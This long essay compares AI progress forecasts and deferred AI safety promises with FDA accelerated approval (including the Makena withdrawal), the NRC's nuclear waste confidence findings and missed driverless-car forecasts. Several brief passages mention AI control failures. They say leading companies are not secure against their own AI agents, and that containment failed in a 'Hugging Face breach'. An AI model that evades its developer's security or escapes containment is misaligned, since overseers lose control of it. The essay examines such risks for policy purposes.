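Over the Labor Day weekend in September 2026, OpenAI described how AI was speeding up the company's research. That same weekend its chief scientist, Pachocki, treated the acceleration as a reason for AI companies to slow down voluntarily (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). One reason to keep going, according to the company's post *Research acceleration* (2026), was that automated researchers could help solve alignment and build defences against other powerful AI. OpenAI added that this didn't necessarily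 make rapid self-improvement a goal it should pursue.

Anthropic also thinks very capable systems may be close, a belief that can make a safeguard seem both more necessary and less practical. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, it projected that in 2027 AI could do tasks that take a person weeks, and argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause development. But it also said a pause would be hard to arrange, partly because time is short. Countries took decades to build the inspection systems and trust behind earlier arms treaties, it wrote, and "We don't have that long."

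Some people use forecasts that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive soon to dismiss a cost altogether. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, cites Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who argued that people are not set up to coordinate on climate change, so the world should build more data centres because AGI has the best chance of solving it. Schmidt was talking about emissions, but a developer could excuse skipping a safety test in the same way, by saying there is no time to lose and the next system will repair any damage. That argument fails if the next system is late or is itself the one that needed testing.

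Companies also use forecasts to decide which precautions can wait. In March 2025 Dario Amodei described Anthropic's thresholds at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He said that current models posed risks comparable to those of other technologies, but that a model might need the stricter ASL-3 safeguards that year (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). Anthropic activated them for Claude Opus 4 two months later. Waiting made sense in that case because Anthropic could build the safeguards in time. If a safeguard takes three years to build and the tests give one year's warning, the company has to start building it two years before the warning.

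Someone who wants to wait longer could cite the expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, but the experts also give a 25% chance that it will happen by 2039. Overall, that is roughly a 20% chance by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25), which is too high to ignore if a precaution takes ten years to prepare.

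### Ninety percent of the code

At the same meeting, Amodei said he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code in "three to six months", or between June and September 2025, and might be writing "essentially all" of it in twelve months. People have argued about this forecast ever since.

He didn't say whose code he meant, but he was discussing programming as an occupation, so he probably meant code in general. The best figures, however, are for Anthropic's own code. In May 2026, eight months after the later of his two dates, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. According to a footnote, the company's leaders have publicly put the share at 90% or more, but they were including scripts and experimental code. The lower figure may be an undercount, because Anthropic can't trace every line that Claude wrote.

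So the forecast may have come true at Anthropic on the broader count, though the footnote gives no date. It almost certainly failed as a forecast about programming in general, since Anthropic probably uses AI for coding more than most companies do. Amodei was still right about the direction. Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code was in the low single digits before February 2025, and anyone who expected it to stay there was much further off than he was.

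The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of how much human work AI has replaced, because that share can rise steeply just because the total amount of code grows. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the other 20% was 1.6 times the engineer's 2024 output (8 × 0.2). Some of that 20% was auto-generated, so people may well have typed less than before.

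Amodei later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That is a good record for a trend over many years. But an error of even one year is at least twice as long as the period his coding forecast covered, and release decisions often depend on a difference of a few weeks.

How much such an error matters depends on how people used the forecast. A company that expected AI to write most of its code by September 2025, and hired more people to review it, would have been ready somewhat early. The preparation would still have been useful, because Anthropic has since found that human review is a bottleneck. A company that skipped a test because it thought it had only six months would have taken an unnecessary risk.

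### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI both set the goal of creating an automated research intern and judged that it had reached it. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* reports that in October 2025 Sam Altman called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He also wrote that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of chips and that OpenAI might fail completely.

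On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal, an intern, "according to our measurements". It used "intern" to mean a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) had already described the goal in March as handling tasks of a few days.

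But OpenAI's definition did not specify how many of these tasks the system had to complete, or how much help people could give it. In the six months before the announcement, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded those with uncertain outcomes. The interventions don't refute the claim, because an intern works under direction, but it is hard to say what result would have refuted it.

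OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday in its research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. High-level planning was still a very small share of the agents' output.

The goal for 2028 is even less definite. Altman said that OpenAI would build "a true automated AI researcher and define what that means", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. If OpenAI publishes that definition well before the deadline, outsiders will be able to check whether the company has met it. An early definition would also help with safety rules, because a company may want to announce a research milestone early to impress investors but delay declaring that the same system has crossed a safety threshold.

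### How closely events have followed AI 2027

The best-known forecast from outside the companies is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming and then AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Co-author Eli Lifland said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that they had wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed one could be. Its timing was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing.

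*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, compared the pace of events with the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out, and the scenario had valuations reaching $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI reached that figure in October, so the rise took about six months instead of two, a third of the predicted pace. Its revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly ahead of the forecast of $18 billion. Across all the quantitative measures, the project estimated that progress was at roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

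The end of 2027 is about 32 months after the scenario's publication. Dividing 32 by 0.65 gives about 49 months, which moves the forecast for superintelligence to mid-2029. Slower expected growth in computing power and research staff moves it further, to mid-2030.

The grade depends heavily on which version of the forecast the results are compared with. One measure was the length of programming tasks, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time. AI was improving on schedule when compared with a central path from the authors' 2025 model (1.04 times the predicted pace), but a third slower than the curve they had published (0.66 times). The published curve contained an error.

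In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) regraded the scenario at 70% to 90% of its predicted pace and used 75% to estimate new dates. Some of that improvement may not be real, because the update also changed the set of predictions. It dropped the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025, which included a bad miss on a programming test, and some compute forecasts. Forecasters who grade their own work have a lot of discretion, though these forecasters explained what they had changed and admitted that they might be subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

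Their biggest error was expecting the public to become much more concerned about AI by 2026. The scenario was also less accurate about security than about AI capabilities. They had expected the leading company to be secure by then against criminal hacking groups and disgruntled employees, but they now doubt that Anthropic or OpenAI is, partly because neither company is secure against its own AI agents.

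Kokotajlo has also revised his forecast of when an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. According to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. Revising a forecast in response to evidence is good practice, but a company that had planned its safety work around the late-2029 median would have lost more than a year of preparation time.

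### Errors in both directions

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey that recorded forecasts from 421 people, most of them fairly new to the field. Half expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so the sample was not neutral.

| Measure for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
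| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks. Their largest benchmark error was on Cybench, where they underestimated a dangerous skill. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to High, which it did. Many had not expected models to give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. Events with a 30% chance happen fairly often, so this forecast isn't clearly a mistake on its own. It still matters because developers choose safeguards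 partly by judging how soon models will be able to give such help.

Another forecasting question was whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion. Nobody could grade the answers, because OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025. Any forecast that relies on a company's own ratings can become impossible to grade if the company stops rating that risk.

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate over one year as those who expected it later, so a good one-year record is weak evidence that a forecaster is right about the next ten years.

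More cautious groups have often underestimated AI progress. In 2022, 169 experts and proven forecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Both groups underestimated AI progress on questions that resolved by mid-2025, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The experts were no more accurate overall than the forecasters, though both did substantially better than educated members of the public. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best score on a hard programming benchmark would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Based on results after the survey closed, the institute concluded that the median expert had substantially underestimated progress.

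Some company leaders have instead overestimated AI progress. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, which grades a list of such claims, rates the prediction mostly false, though it notes that AI's uneven abilities make the prediction hard to judge.

A single wrong number can throw off a longer forecast. The researcher Ajeya Cotra built an influential model of when transformative AI would arrive, which the blogger Scott Alexander later reviewed. According to his review, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Cotra came close on spending and the price of computing, but assumed that better algorithms would add 30% a year to what a given amount of computing could do. He put the true figure at about 200%. Cotra had taken the 30% figure mainly from one paper about a fairly easy image-recognition task.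 Over five years, 30% annual growth multiplies the effect by 3.7 (1.3⁵), while 200% growth multiplies it by 243 (3⁵).

Forecasters have also expected society to react sooner than it did. Kokotajlo published an earlier scenario in 2021, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of his later co-authors, calls it almost entirely right. He predicted American limits on chip exports to China for mid-2024, and they came in late 2022. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than he expected. But the rise in AI-generated propaganda that he predicted did not happen. The 2025 survey and *AI 2027* both overestimated public concern. These cases are few, but they should worry any developer that expects public pressure to slow the industry by the time its models become dangerous.

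*How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012) gives a reason to distrust predicted dates for human-level AI in particular. In it, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions and found that over a third placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction. This suggests that many people chose dates near enough to be interesting but too distant to be proved wrong soon. The paper also reported that experts' predictions looked just like other people's, but Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts later traced that finding to a spreadsheet error.

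### Do the forecasts serve the companies?

The AI Now Institute argues that the industry profits from talk of AGI. If AGI always seems about to arrive, investors keep paying for data centres, and governments have an excuse not to deal with the harms AI already causes. The term is also vague enough for companies to define as they like. In one agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, AGI meant AI that could generate $100 billion in profits. The institute adds that people who warn of extinction also help the companies by making flawed products seem all-powerful.

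It also cites a 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, in which 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. It compares today's spending with the Strategic Computing Initiative, a failed American programme of the 1980s that spent a billion dollars on computing power in the hope of general advances in AI.

AI companies stand to gain from their forecasts, which is a good reason to check them against forecasts by people with less to gain. Those people usually expect slower progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of expert forecasts "fall far short" of the warnings from the heads of AI companies.

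But many of them still expect progress to be fast. Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and became one of the industry's best-known critics, expects AI to automate programming within a few years. *Situational Awareness*, a two-year scorecard on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, gives AGI about a 28% chance by 2030. The scorecard describes its comparisons as approximate. Even enthusiasts can underestimate the industry, as they did in the 2025 survey, when they expected barely half the revenue that the three companies went on to make. The survey of researchers does not settle the matter, because it asked whether current methods would lead to AGI, and a model can give dangerous help with a weapon long before anyone would call it AGI.

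Anthropic's most ambitious forecast is that powerful AI will arrive by early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, puts the chance of this at about 6%, yet concludes that society is "massively underpreparing" for such systems. A 6% chance is too low for a company to reasonably skip a test on the grounds that powerful AI is about to arrive, but high enough to give governments and developers good reason to prepare for it.

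## What happened when medicine and nuclear power approved first and waited for proof?

Most promises about AI safety are too recent to judge. American drug and nuclear regulators have accepted promises of later proof for decades, so there are results to examine. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves some drugs before anyone knows whether they help patients live longer or better. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed reactors based on a forecast that the country would eventually have a place to bury their waste.

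### How accelerated approval works

The FDA normally approves a drug on evidence that it improves how patients feel, function or survive. Trials that measure this can take years, which people with a serious disease may not have. Since 1992 the FDA has therefore been able to grant accelerated approval based on an earlier sign, called a surrogate endpoint, that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", such as a shrinking tumour. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients benefit. If the trial fails, or the company doesn't pursue it diligently, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

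Tumour shrinkage and slower growth, which cancer trials use as early signs of benefit, have only a weak to moderate association with longer survival or better quality of life, according to *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025). The trials behind an accelerated approval also tend to be smaller or shorter than usual. The FDA acknowledges in *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) that they may miss rare or delayed side effects.

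### How the cancer drugs turned out

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) had a main sample of 46 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017, which gave the companies more than five years to finish their trials. According to the American Association for Cancer Research's summary, *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024), only 43% of the drugs had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials, yet the FDA had converted 63% to regular approval. Another 22% had left the market, and 15% were still waiting for an outcome after a median of 6.3 years.

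Twenty drugs had shown a benefit, 19 had not, and seven had no results yet. About half of the drugs with results had therefore succeeded, a little more than the headline figure of 43%, which also counts the seven without results.

The conversions to regular approval are harder to defend. The FDA converted 29 of the 46 drugs, so at least nine were converted without having shown that patients lived longer or better. Liu and his co-authors also looked at 48 conversions among 129 approvals from 2013 to 2023. The FDA based 40% of these conversions on longer survival and 44% on a longer time before the cancer grew or the patient died. Most of the rest relied on tumour shrinkage. The FDA converted one drug after its confirmatory trial had failed.

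Some patients may value slowing their cancer's growth even if they don't live longer. But if the FDA accepts one surrogate endpoint as confirmation of another, nobody learns what the confirmatory trial was supposed to establish. Edward Cliff, one of the study's authors, pointed out that the FDA also gives up much of its leverage when it converts the approval, because it then becomes harder to get further trials finished or to withdraw the drug.

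Early approval also extended patients' lives. Naci and colleagues studied 90 cancer uses of drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. They estimated that 178,708 people on Medicare, the public insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over, got these drugs before the FDA converted the approvals to regular ones or withdrew them. By the end of 2022 these patients had gained 76,164 years of life in total, an average of about five months each.

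Few patients gained anything close to the average. Three approvals, including nivolumab for melanoma and pembrolizumab for a common form of lung cancer, produced 68% of the total gain. Almost half of the 90 uses produced no gain, and four appear to have shortened lives. About 17% of the patients received a drug for a use that later lost its approval. Naci and colleagues counted no gain where survival data were missing, so the true total could be higher.

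If the FDA had waited for full proof, some patients with melanoma or lung cancer would have died before the drugs that could have helped them became available. Imatinib, an earlier drug approved before full proof, greatly improved the outlook for people with chronic myeloid leukaemia. To avoid every failure, the FDA would have had to approve far fewer drugs early, and it might well have held back some of these.

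The benefit depends heavily on how quickly the FDA acts on the results. For breast cancer, Naci and colleagues found that uses with a survival benefit took 16.3 months on average to reach conversion or withdrawal, whereas uses without one took 36.4 months. Suppose that half the drugs work and that each drug gains the same number of new patients every month. The share of early patients who receive a drug that doesn't lengthen life is then

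36.4 / (16.3 + 36.4) = 69%

Even if half the drugs worked, more than two-thirds of the early patients would get an ineffective one, because it takes longer to reach a verdict on ineffective drugs.

### Makena

In February 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a hormone injection for women pregnant with one baby who had previously had a spontaneous premature birth. In the trial behind the approval, women who took the drug were less likely to give birth before 37 weeks. The trial did not show that their babies were healthier, and was not designed to. The FDA judged that fewer premature births would probably mean healthier babies, and required the manufacturer to check this with a specific further trial.

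That trial enrolled nearly four times as many women and found no significant effect on illness and death among newborns. It also found no effect on premature birth, so it failed to reproduce the result that had justified the approval.

The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena in October 2020, and the manufacturer asked for a hearing. *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023) describes the dispute. The manufacturer, Covis, argued that the confirmatory trial had enrolled women at lower risk, most of them outside the United States. It pointed to a group of 87 high-risk women in the trial who seemed to benefit. It also argued that premature birth disproportionately affects minority communities, who would be left without a treatment.

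The two groups of women did differ, but the FDA's reviewers found no sign that this explained the different results. When they applied one of Covis's new analyses to a similar group in the original trial, the supposed pattern disappeared. Covis had also chosen its high-risk group after seeing the data, and anyone who searches enough groups will find one that did well by chance.

A committee of outside experts voted 15–0 that the trial had not confirmed that Makena benefited babies. It also voted 13–1, with one abstention, that the evidence did not show the drug was effective at preventing premature births. Several members stressed that nobody had proved the drug useless. But one member, Dr Ellenberg, said that "nobody needs a drug that doesn't work", and the committee voted 14–1 against leaving it on the market during another trial.

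The FDA agreed, and on 6 April 2023 it withdrew its approval of Makena and eight generic versions (FDA, 2023). According to Fortune (2023), this was the first time the agency had formally forced a drug with accelerated approval off the market. Earlier manufacturers had withdrawn their drugs voluntarily once the FDA made its intentions clear.

Without the required trial, doctors might still be prescribing Makena. But the drug was on sale for more than 12 years, including two and a half years after the FDA's reviewers had proposed removing it. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, spent nearly $700 million on it between 2018 and 2021, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. Women who took it also risked blood clots and allergic reactions for a benefit that nobody could demonstrate.

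### Late trials and the 2022 reform

Makena was an extreme case, but late trials are common. In *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, the inspector general of the US health department counted 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2021. Of these, 104 still had unfinished trials, and 35 of those were past their original completion date. Four were between five and almost 12 years late. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that half of all the approvals had completed trials, which took 48 months on average.

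According to RAPS, Anjali Deshmukh and colleagues examined 177 confirmatory trials for approvals from 2012 to mid-2021 and found that 54% had missed their due date. That is more than the inspector general found, but the two counts are compatible because the inspector general looked for overdue trials that were still unfinished, whereas Deshmukh's team also included trials that had finished late.

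When a trial starts after approval, patients have little reason to join and risk receiving a placebo, because they can already get the drug from their doctor. The patient representative at the Makena hearing said that if the drug were on the market, "I would find a way to get it". A company that is already selling the drug also has less reason to finish the trial quickly.

In December 2022 Congress let the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Companies must also report on their progress about every six months. Under the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025, a trial generally counts as under way if it meets three conditions:

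- It has a completion date that is realistic for a company working diligently.
- The company's progress and plans give good reason to expect it to finish on time.
- It has begun to enrol patients.

If the FDA expects recruitment to become especially difficult after approval, it may require the company to finish enrolling patients first. It may waive the requirement in other cases, for example for some very rare diseases or for a drug that can be tested only during an outbreak.

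The FDA used this power in March 2024, when it turned down two applications from Regeneron for a blood cancer drug because the confirmatory trials had not progressed far enough, according to Fierce Pharma's *'Most' cancer meds approved under FDA's accelerated pathway couldn't prove survival benefit*. There is also some evidence that starting trials early helps. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (2025) found that trials which began before accelerated approval finished sooner. But part of the reason may be that companies start early when they are confident in a drug, since trials of more beneficial drugs also finished faster.

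The inspector general's figures stop in May 2022, before the reform, so they can't show whether it has reduced delays. In 2025, the FDA said the median time from accelerated approval to confirmation for cancer drugs was about three years and falling. But that median covers only drugs that the FDA went on to confirm, and the worst delays tend to involve the others.

### Waste confidence

Spent nuclear fuel stays dangerous for far longer than any reactor operates. Experts agree that the best permanent solution is a repository deep underground, but the United States has never opened one for fuel from civilian power plants. The plants keep the fuel on site, first in deep pools of water and sometimes later in steel and concrete casks.

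*State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Sentelle, 2012), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, recounts how the NRC went on licensing reactors without a repository for their spent fuel. In 1979 the same court had told the NRC to consider whether there was "reasonable assurance" that off-site storage for the fuel would be available by the time the plants' licences expired. In its first "waste confidence" decision, in 1984, the NRC found that a repository was technically feasible and would be available by 2007–2009, and that the fuel would be safe at the plants for at least 30 years after their licensed lives.

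In 1990 the NRC moved its expected date for a repository to 2025, which meant a wait of 35 years, up from about 25 in 1984. In 2010 it dropped the date and found that a repository would be available "when necessary". It also doubled the period it considered safe for keeping fuel at a closed plant, from 30 years to 60. By then the Department of Energy had abandoned some 20 years of work on a repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and there was no candidate site to replace it.

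The NRC built these findings into its environmental reviews for new reactor licences and licence renewals, according to its *Waste Confidence*. Opponents of a particular plant therefore could not reopen the general question of whether the waste would ever have a permanent disposal site.

Four states, a Native American community and several environmental groups challenged the 2010 decision, and in June 2012 the court struck it down. The judges objected that the NRC had never examined what would happen if no repository opened. Chief Judge David Sentelle wrote that they shared the challengers' "considerable skepticism" about whether anyone could build a repository, but they did not rule on that question or require the NRC to name a date.

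Under American environmental law, an agency has to consider both the probability of a harm and its consequences. It can ignore the consequences only if the probability is effectively zero. "Reasonable assurance" that there will be a repository leaves the probability of failure well above zero. Suppose, hypothetically, that there is a 20% chance the spent fuel stays at the plants permanently, causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, which an agency would ignore if it considered only the 80% chance of success.

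The court found similar gaps in the NRC's conclusion that fuel could stay at closed plants for 60 years. The NRC had reasoned that leaks from storage pools had so far done negligible harm to health. Sentelle wrote that this revealed little about the next several decades, since earlier leaks might have been harmless because of where they happened or "even sheer luck". The NRC also relied on its own inspections, but he did not accept a regulator being "on duty" as scientific evidence that pools wouldn't leak. The NRC had estimated the probability of fires but not their consequences.

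The NRC then prepared a new analysis of continued storage. The same court, the D.C. Circuit (2016), upheld it but observed that the country still lacked a permanent solution. The NRC had repaired its reasoning without getting any closer to a repository, and none had opened by the end of 2025.

The government also missed its legal deadline for taking spent fuel from the power companies. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act required the Department of Energy to start by the end of January 1998, but it never did, and the companies have won billions of dollars in damages for the cost of storing the fuel themselves. Taxpayers have paid those damages, so the penalty has put little pressure on the people who could choose a site.

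### Comparing them with AI releases

Accelerated approval has a mixed record, but it sometimes led to evidence of whether a drug worked, while waste confidence never led to a repository. The table compares the two systems with current practice in AI.

| | Accelerated approval | Waste confidence | AI releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named duty | The manufacturer must run a specified trial | The government must provide a repository; the NRC only predicted that it would | Mostly whatever the developer's own framework promises |
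| Deadline | Agreed for each trial, often missed | 2007–2009, then 2025, then "when necessary" | Few, mostly for documents |
| Outside judge | The FDA, with expert advisers | A court, which reviewed the NRC's reasoning | The EU's AI Office; state attorneys general for breaches of the law |
| Consequence of failure | The drug can lose its approval | The NRC had to redo its analysis | Fines, or a delay that the developer chooses |
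| Ability to reverse | Sales can stop, but patients can't undo treatment | Plants can close, but the waste remains | A developer can switch off a model on its own servers, but can't recall downloaded weights |

The most important difference between the drug and nuclear cases is who had to provide the proof. A company that sells a drug must also run the trial, and may have to stop selling the drug if the trial fails. Power companies benefited from the NRC's forecast and kept their licences when it proved wrong, but they could not build a repository themselves, and those who could had little to lose by waiting.

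An AI developer that lacks a test of its own model is in much the same position as a drug company, because it can pay for the test and withdraw the model if the result is bad. But American regulators can't withdraw approval from a model, because models don't need their approval. Under the European Code of Practice, companies can defer only some of the paperwork, which is a much smaller concession than accelerated approval.

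A developer that relies on safety methods that don't exist yet is in a position closer to the NRC's. OpenAI's 2023 plan to solve alignment within four years included a date, as the NRC's 1984 finding did. A company that expects the methods to arrive by the time people need them gives no date, like the NRC when it said "when necessary". The court's question to the NRC also applies to that company, which would have to explain what will happen to the models already in use, and to the people affected by them, if the methods don't arrive.

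The 2022 drug reform is probably the easiest part of this history to copy. A developer that wants to release a model before an outside evaluation is finished could be required first to give the evaluators access, agree on an end date and show that the work is on schedule. Apollo Research had declined to make an assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, so there was none that could have met this standard. As with drugs, these conditions should be enforced before release, while the developer still has something to gain by meeting them.

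The comparison with drugs has limits, though. Accelerated approval is for seriously ill people with few alternatives, and most of the risk falls on the patients who choose the drug. But a drug can also affect people who didn't choose it. One study raised the possibility that children exposed to Makena's active ingredient in the womb had a higher risk of cancer, although the FDA's reviewers thought the study had limitations. Harm to people who never chose the product is a central concern with AI, and a person who wants a better chatbot has a much weaker claim to early access than a person with melanoma.

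Medicine also has an established way to find out whether a drug works. Researchers can give half the patients the drug and the other half a placebo, and count how many in each group survive. The drug stays the same throughout the trial. No comparable trial can show that an AI model won't attempt something catastrophic when it has the opportunity. By the time a three-year study ended, the developer would also have replaced the model several times.

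Geologists already broadly knew how to build a nuclear waste repository, and the main obstacles were political. Nobody yet knows how to make much more capable AI reliably safe, which makes AI look worse by comparison. But an AI developer can stop training stronger models without leaving behind a growing stock of dangerous waste, provided it has kept control of the models it already has.

The government's delay in building a repository has been tolerable so far because pools and casks have held the spent fuel for decades, despite some leaks. The nearest equivalent for AI is containment, which failed in the Hugging Face breach, so a developer that falls behind on safety research can't count on having decades to catch up.

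## What went wrong with forecasts for driverless cars, large projects and climate technology?

The maker of Makena had a product and still had to prove that it worked. People who forecast driverless cars, cheap railways and carbon-capturing power stations often had no product yet, but their forecasts still led others to invest, approve a project or put off an unpopular decision.

### Driverless cars

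Engineers rank automated driving by level. At Level 2, a car can steer and brake, but a person has to watch the road at all times. At Level 4, the car drives without supervision under certain conditions, such as within one city. Most of the famous forecasts were about cars at Level 4 or above.

| Date | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Google's co-founder Sergey Brin: ordinary people will ride in self-driving cars within five years | Waymo, formerly Google's car project, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 |
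| December 2015 | Tesla: complete autonomy in about two years | Drivers still had to supervise their cars in 2017 |
| August 2016 | Ford: a ride-hailing car with no steering wheel or pedals in 2021 | Ford shut its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| November 2017 | General Motors: large robotaxi fleets in big cities in 2019 | Its Cruise division missed the date, and GM stopped funding robotaxis in December 2024 |
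| March 2018 | Waymo and Jaguar: up to 20,000 cars in the first two years of production | Waymo had roughly 2,500 cars in November 2025 |
| 2019 | Tesla: driverless robotaxis "next year" | None in 2020 |
| 2020 | Tesla: robotaxis the following year | None in 2021 |
| August 2022 | Tesla: Full Self-Driving ready by the end of the year, perhaps in Europe too | A test version reached North American customers in November, but not Europe |
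| January 2025 | Tesla: paid rides without supervision in Austin by June | Rides began in June, with a safety monitor in the car |
| 2025 | Tesla: robotaxis available to half the US population by the end of the year | About 30 cars in Austin and 130 in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 2026 | Tesla: robotaxis "probably" widespread in the US by the end of the year | When the forecast was new, Tesla had some cars without monitors in three Texas cities |

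The Tesla forecasts all came from Elon Musk, its chief executive. By the time Tesla prepared to launch in Austin with 10 or 12 cars, he had missed the dates he gave in 2019 and 2020, according to AP News' *Would you hail a 'robotaxi'?* (2025). CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk’s Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* (2026) points out that he has been getting such dates wrong for about a decade. Musk once promised over a million robotaxis for the following year. At the end of 2025 Tesla had about 160, according to IBTimes UK's *From 1,500 Cars to Just 30*.

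Tesla's robotaxi service met Musk's January 2025 deadline, but it did not deliver the unsupervised rides he had promised if a monitor in the car counts as supervision. Supercar Blondie's *How Tesla is getting on with the 31 predictions* says the service arrived "right on schedule", but Briefly's *Elon Musk made a lot of promises for Tesla Robotaxi in 2025* reports that a monitor was still sitting in the front passenger seat six months later.

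Brin did much better. His five years turned out to be eight, and even then only for people in part of one metropolitan area.

### Why demonstrations misled people

By the mid-2010s several companies could show a car driving itself through traffic. Some demonstrations were less impressive than they looked. Tesla published a video of one in 2016, and an engineer later testified that the company had mapped the route in advance. But even an honest demonstration is weak evidence of safety, because it is too short to include the situations that cause most problems.

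A car that makes a serious mistake once every 1,000 miles on average has about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of completing a 100-mile demonstration without one. Human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates are involved in an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles. Not every serious mistake injures someone, but a car that completes the demonstration without one could still be much less safe than human drivers.

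As with other software, the rarest faults take the longest to remove. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a car has three faults, which show up every 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 miles. If engineers need to see a fault ten times to fix it, they can fix the most common one after 10,000 miles, which removes 90% of the failures, but they need a million miles to fix the rarest. After 10,000 miles, an observer who counts failures would think the project was nearly finished, though the engineers had done only 1% of the driving.

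Real roads have far more than three kinds of rare event. Elias Martinez, one of the earliest testers of Tesla's system, told Fortune (2025) that the software had "come a long way" in four years and worked most of the time. It was still running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. Both observations fit a system whose remaining faults are uncommon but serious.

### Waymo's crash record

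For one company, the safety evidence did arrive. By the end of June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo publishes a comparison with human drivers over the same distance:

| Crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
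| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo takes data on its own crashes from the reports that American regulators require. For human drivers, it uses police records and mileage estimates from the same areas, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It counts every crash in which its car hit something or was hit, regardless of fault.

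Regulators estimate that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to allow for this. Without the adjustment, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles (3.77 × 0.68), and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. Waymo doesn't make this adjustment for airbag deployments or serious injuries, where its advantage is at least as large.

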